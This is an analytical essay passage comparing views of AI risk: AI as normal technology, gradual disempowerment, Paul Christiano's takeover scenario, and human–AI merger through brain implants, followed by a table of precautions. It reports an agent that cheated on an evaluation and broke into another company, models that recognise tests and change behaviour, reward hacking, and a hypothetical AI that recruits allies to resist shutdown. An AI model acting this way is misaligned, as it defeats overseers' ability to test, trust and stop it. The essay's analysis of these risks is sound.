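A combination of people and AI that passed Rainey's test still might not think as a single unit. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) describes five levels at which people and AI can work together. At the lowest, someone could lose the AI without having to change their mental routines. At the highest, the person and the AI would jointly keep and revise the same memories of events and use them for many purposes, in keeping with the person's goals. Shi considers that level "not established" and notes that even an indispensable navigation system can remain an outside aid.

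A person and a tool could also form one mind without becoming a single evolutionary unit. Clark and Chalmers may be right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but his children would not be born with his beliefs, and they could throw the notebook away.

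## What the comparison implies for AI risk

People who think AI resembles earlier machines tend to worry about different dangers from people who think it doesn't. If AI is like electricity, the likely problems are accidents, crime and companies that profit at other people's expense, all of which governments have dealt with before. If AI differs in some important way, the usual remedies could work well on those problems and still not address the worst danger.

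### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI is important, but argue that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects on the economy will take decades.

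"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the economy slowly because a better model changes little by itself. Companies have to turn it into products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned their factories. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

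The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports American surveys of workers aged 18 to 64 that fit this picture fairly well so far.

| | Late 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours it saved, by their own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of work hours involving AI will reach half in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same amount each year, or in eight to nine years if it keeps growing by the same percentage. These figures cover only two points in time, which fit both projections equally well, so we can't tell from them how long the change will take. Only the first projection takes the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

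AI is also used in most occupations, but often by a minority of their workers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of its research suggests that AI laboratories have moved much faster than the average office. Narayanan responded to that estimate in September 2026 by pointing out that many software teams already had AI writing nearly all their code and still needed engineers. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He considers the resulting human bottleneck good for safety.

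Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters. Its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, aren't geopolitical.

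A more direct contest had a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. The prediction still holds, but only narrowly. The idea that people were already near the limit will gain support if AI stays level with them for several years, and will turn out to be wrong if AI pulls ahead.

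### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, so they mainly favor resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whoever designed them. They are much less supportive of rules that limit powerful models to a few organizations, because when many products depend on a few models, one flaw affects them all.

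The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of jobs but not of danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concludes that AI isn't normal, because new abilities emerge that even its developers didn't foresee. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

In reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since attackers, unlike businesses, can use AI without first reorganising how they work. But it argues that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so banning them would delay misuse only briefly. Keeping them out of circulation for longer would require increasing control over what researchers can publish. The paper also admits that the American government has done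 little to build resilience, which weakens its case because defences can't protect anyone until they are funded.

Their argument about AI pursuing the wrong goal assumes that testing will expose the problem early. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. The OpenAI agent that cheated on an evaluation in July 2026 fits this only in part, because the failure came to light in testing but the agent had already broken into another company.

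Narayanan makes an exception for AI systems that improve their own successors in a closed loop that never requires people to take part. He thinks people could lose control if that happened, and he would rather regulate the loop than limit computing power. The exception matters because such a loop would make AI abnormal even in his own terms.

### When nobody needs the workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect gradual change, and they find it frightening. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

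1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly provide things that people want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI becomes better or cheaper at that work, firms and governments need people less, and people have less power to steer them.
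4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. A loss in one system makes the others harder to defend. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps them replace more.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence events, and may not be able to secure even food and energy.

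In the United States, wages and other pay for work make up about 60% of the economy's income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its output. A café's customers have money to buy coffee because employers need their work. AI could reduce both the need for their work and their spending at the same time.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers get 60 of them. AI then doubles output to 200, but the workers' share falls to 10%, or 20 units. A tax of about 22% on the 180 units that go to the owners would give the workers back the 40 they lost, so in purely financial terms the problem is easy to solve. However, 40 of the workers' 60 units would then depend on someone deciding to keep paying them, whereas before AI they got all 60 because production stopped without them.

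Kulveit and colleagues expect the same change in government. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. They also expect skills to decline early, because if people think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it and fewer firms will pay for the training. That makes replacing workers both easier and more necessary.

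Cars and phones changed what work people did without removing the need for people. Car factories employed workers who could then buy cars, and even a company that makes its money from users' attention needs users with money to spend. If AI ended the need for people, it would do something none of the earlier machines did, even if no single year felt very different from the last. Samuel Butler's fictional opponent of machines feared that they would gain mastery over people through small steps of this kind, though he thought they would keep needing people for a long time.

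The need for labour is not the only thing that keeps a government responsive to its citizens. Norway's government gets a large income from oil and could manage with less from its citizens' work, yet it serves them well. The country was a stable democracy with strong courts and unions before it found the oil, and those institutions decided where the money went. People who don't work, such as pensioners, also do well in many democracies because they vote.

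But Norwegians still do nearly all of Norway's work, including policing and defence. A government that ignored them would face strikes, resignations and perhaps an army that refused orders. Norway therefore doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed its citizens for none of this work, and no such state has been observed. It does suggest that countries should decide who gets the income from AI while workers still have leverage.

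*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in gradual scenarios, which assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to a political crisis that stops the progress. That is possible, but only if the crisis comes while people still have enough power to force a stop.

So far, American labour figures show little sign of the process. In May 2026 unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The share of income that goes to workers would be a better warning than unemployment, since people can keep their jobs while their work becomes less valuable.

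### A takeover within three years

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, expects something much faster. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

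Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). He also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026). Together, the two estimates imply that such a system, once built, would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over.

The danger Christiano describes comes from training. Developers reward a model when its work scores well, and a model can learn to get the score without doing what they wanted. Better grading should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

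He also thinks it would be hard to shut down. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he describes an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting aims against each other. Unlike a boiler, such an AI could have supporters who see the people trying to shut it down as the real danger. If a government tried to switch it off, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

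Models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. The cars' software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution until the test was over, which American regulators made public in 2015. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could read the code and find the people responsible. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find out why it behaves differently simply by reading its code.

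This makes reassuring test results harder to interpret. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. Limited capability will stop keeping the risk low as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

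How soon that happens depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had progressed as much in one year as they would have in about two at the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR stressed that these estimates were uncertain, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of them, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

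Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to numbers like Christiano's, which is that nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to calculate the probability of an AI takeover. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Without such a basis, estimates of takeover risk vary enormously and mostly reflect the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this.

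They are right that the 10% is not a measurement, but without a record of similar events, a confident estimate of nearly zero has no better basis. Their own example of a speculative risk is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers kept tracking it until they could rule out an impact. Doing the same for AI would mean giving outside researchers much more access to the models and the companies' evidence than METR's two reviews suggest they have now.

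### Joining the machines

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed a different way to avoid conflict, which was for people and AI to become a single team. He argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and said it could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Otherwise, he wrote, people might turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do.

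Altman thought the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and feeds determine how they feel. Elon Musk has said for years that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg. In his view, the problem is that the connection is slow, because people can send very little information to the machine by typing with their thumbs. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to build a faster connection.

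On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. A robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. The device reads signals and sends them to a computer, so he can move a cursor with his thoughts. Before that he had tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. By early 2026 about twenty people had joined the company's trials.

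*The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh with the same title as Altman's essay, goes too far in describing the implant as fusing AI into his brain. The implant works more like a very good mouse, because Arbaugh decides where the cursor should go and can see whether it went there.

Altman is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. The company described itself as a research laboratory and said it would try to reach brain cells with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in the tissue.

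Altman's case rests on a weak assumption, that being joined means having the same interests. Figs and wasps are joined and still compete over every flower. His own examples of the merger weaken his case further, because he complained that the feeds had made him angry and unhappy, and they served the companies that ran them. A closer connection to the same feed would presumably have more of the same effect. People might build the connection for the user's benefit, as doctors do with medical implants, but then the protection would come from who controls the device and not from the merger.

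### Whether a faster link gives more control

A brain implant gives more control to people who can't move or speak. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. He has used his implant daily for two years, without researchers present, to turn his attempts at speech into words, and he works full time.

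For someone who supervises AI agents, checking the work can take much longer than giving the instruction. If typing an instruction takes 30 seconds and checking what the agent did takes ten minutes, a brain link that cut the instruction to three seconds would shorten the whole job by about 4%. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates that people think and act deliberately at only about 10 bits a second, far slower than their senses take in information. If that is right, the delay comes mostly from the person deciding, and a faster connection to the computer wouldn't help much.

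A fast link from brain to AI could even reduce control by removing the moment when a person decides to give an instruction. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines life in 2027 with a headband from Conduit, the company she joined. The headband turns her vague thoughts about some plots into written requests and automatically sends them to AI agents. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and an agent starts updating a chart for it. She presents this as attractive, and it may be for a task as minor as updating a chart.

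The headband would be less attractive for making a payment or sending an angry email. People have many thoughts they would not act on, and typing gives them time to notice which ones those are. The headband's software also fills in gaps by predicting what the wearer might say, so some of the instruction comes from the model. She might approve of the result without being able to tell whether she had wanted it beforehand.

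An implant is also much harder to give up than a phone, or than the overheated beds, which their owners could unplug. More than 350 people who had gone blind received the Argus II, an artificial retina sold by Second Sight. The company ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting the implant, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. Some users then lost their restored vision when a part failed, and removing the implant required more surgery.

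### Precautions under each view

The table gives a rough judgement of how much six precautions would help if each view turned out to be right.

| Precaution | AI is a normal technology | People gradually lose influence | AI seizes control | People merge with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline modes | Much | Little | Little | Much |
| Manual fallback | Much | Some | Some | Much |
| Kept skills | Some | Much | Some | Some |
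| Liability | Much | Some | Little | Some |
| Limits on delegation | Much | Much | Much | Much |
| Slower development | Little | Some | Much | Some |

An offline mode keeps a device's basic functions working when the company's computers fail. Eight Sleep added one to its beds within days, so adding one need not cost much. Regulators could reasonably require it for heating, door locks and implants, though it would not help workers whom no employer needs.

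Manual fallback requires a willing person and equipment such as a valve that turns by hand, a steering wheel, or a paper copy of the patient list. This fallback would help in an ordinary failure and might give people more time to respond to an attack by an AI system, but a capable system trying to keep control could target the fallback first.

Keeping human skills in practice reduces output less than it might seem. Suppose agents double a team's output, and the team works without them on one day out of every 20. It produces 39 units of work instead of 40, a loss of 2.5%, and finds out every month what it can no longer do alone. Hospitals could do the same with the software that marks growths during colonoscopies. The practice also preserves some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues worry people will lose, though not if AI becomes so much better that nobody would pay for human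 work.

Liability works best when a victim can show what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media on this point. When a driverless car hits someone, the cause is usually clear, and Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo partly because it lost its licence. People still disagree about how social media feeds affect users, despite many years of research. Liability also can't deter a company from risking a disaster so large that the company could never pay for the damage, or one that would destroy the courts that could make it pay.

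Limits on delegation can be ordinary. The agent that orders dinner could have a payment card that works only in the food app and stops at $80, and the order could stay cancellable for five minutes. Restricting the card this way is an example of what engineers call least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Stock exchanges also limit trading with circuit breakers, which halt it when prices move too far, and regulators tightened these after the crash of May 2010. These limits don't require a person to approve every action, a step Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become a formality. They would also at least make it harder for a hostile agent to gather money and access.

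People disagree most about slowing development. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence, and the laboratories then couldn't slow down even if their own models were going wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting who may have powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone worse prepared when the restrictions failed. For someone worried about gradual disempowerment, a delay helps mainly if governments use it to decide how people will keep an income and influence.

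Narayanan, OpenAI and Christiano agree more about handing AI research itself over to AI. Narayanan would regulate the closed loop, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Christiano's worst scenario also involves AI systems that build their successors. All three would therefore have reason to accept a rule that people must understand and approve each new generation of AI before it helps build the next. They would still disagree about timing, since Christiano says the laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now", while OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet.
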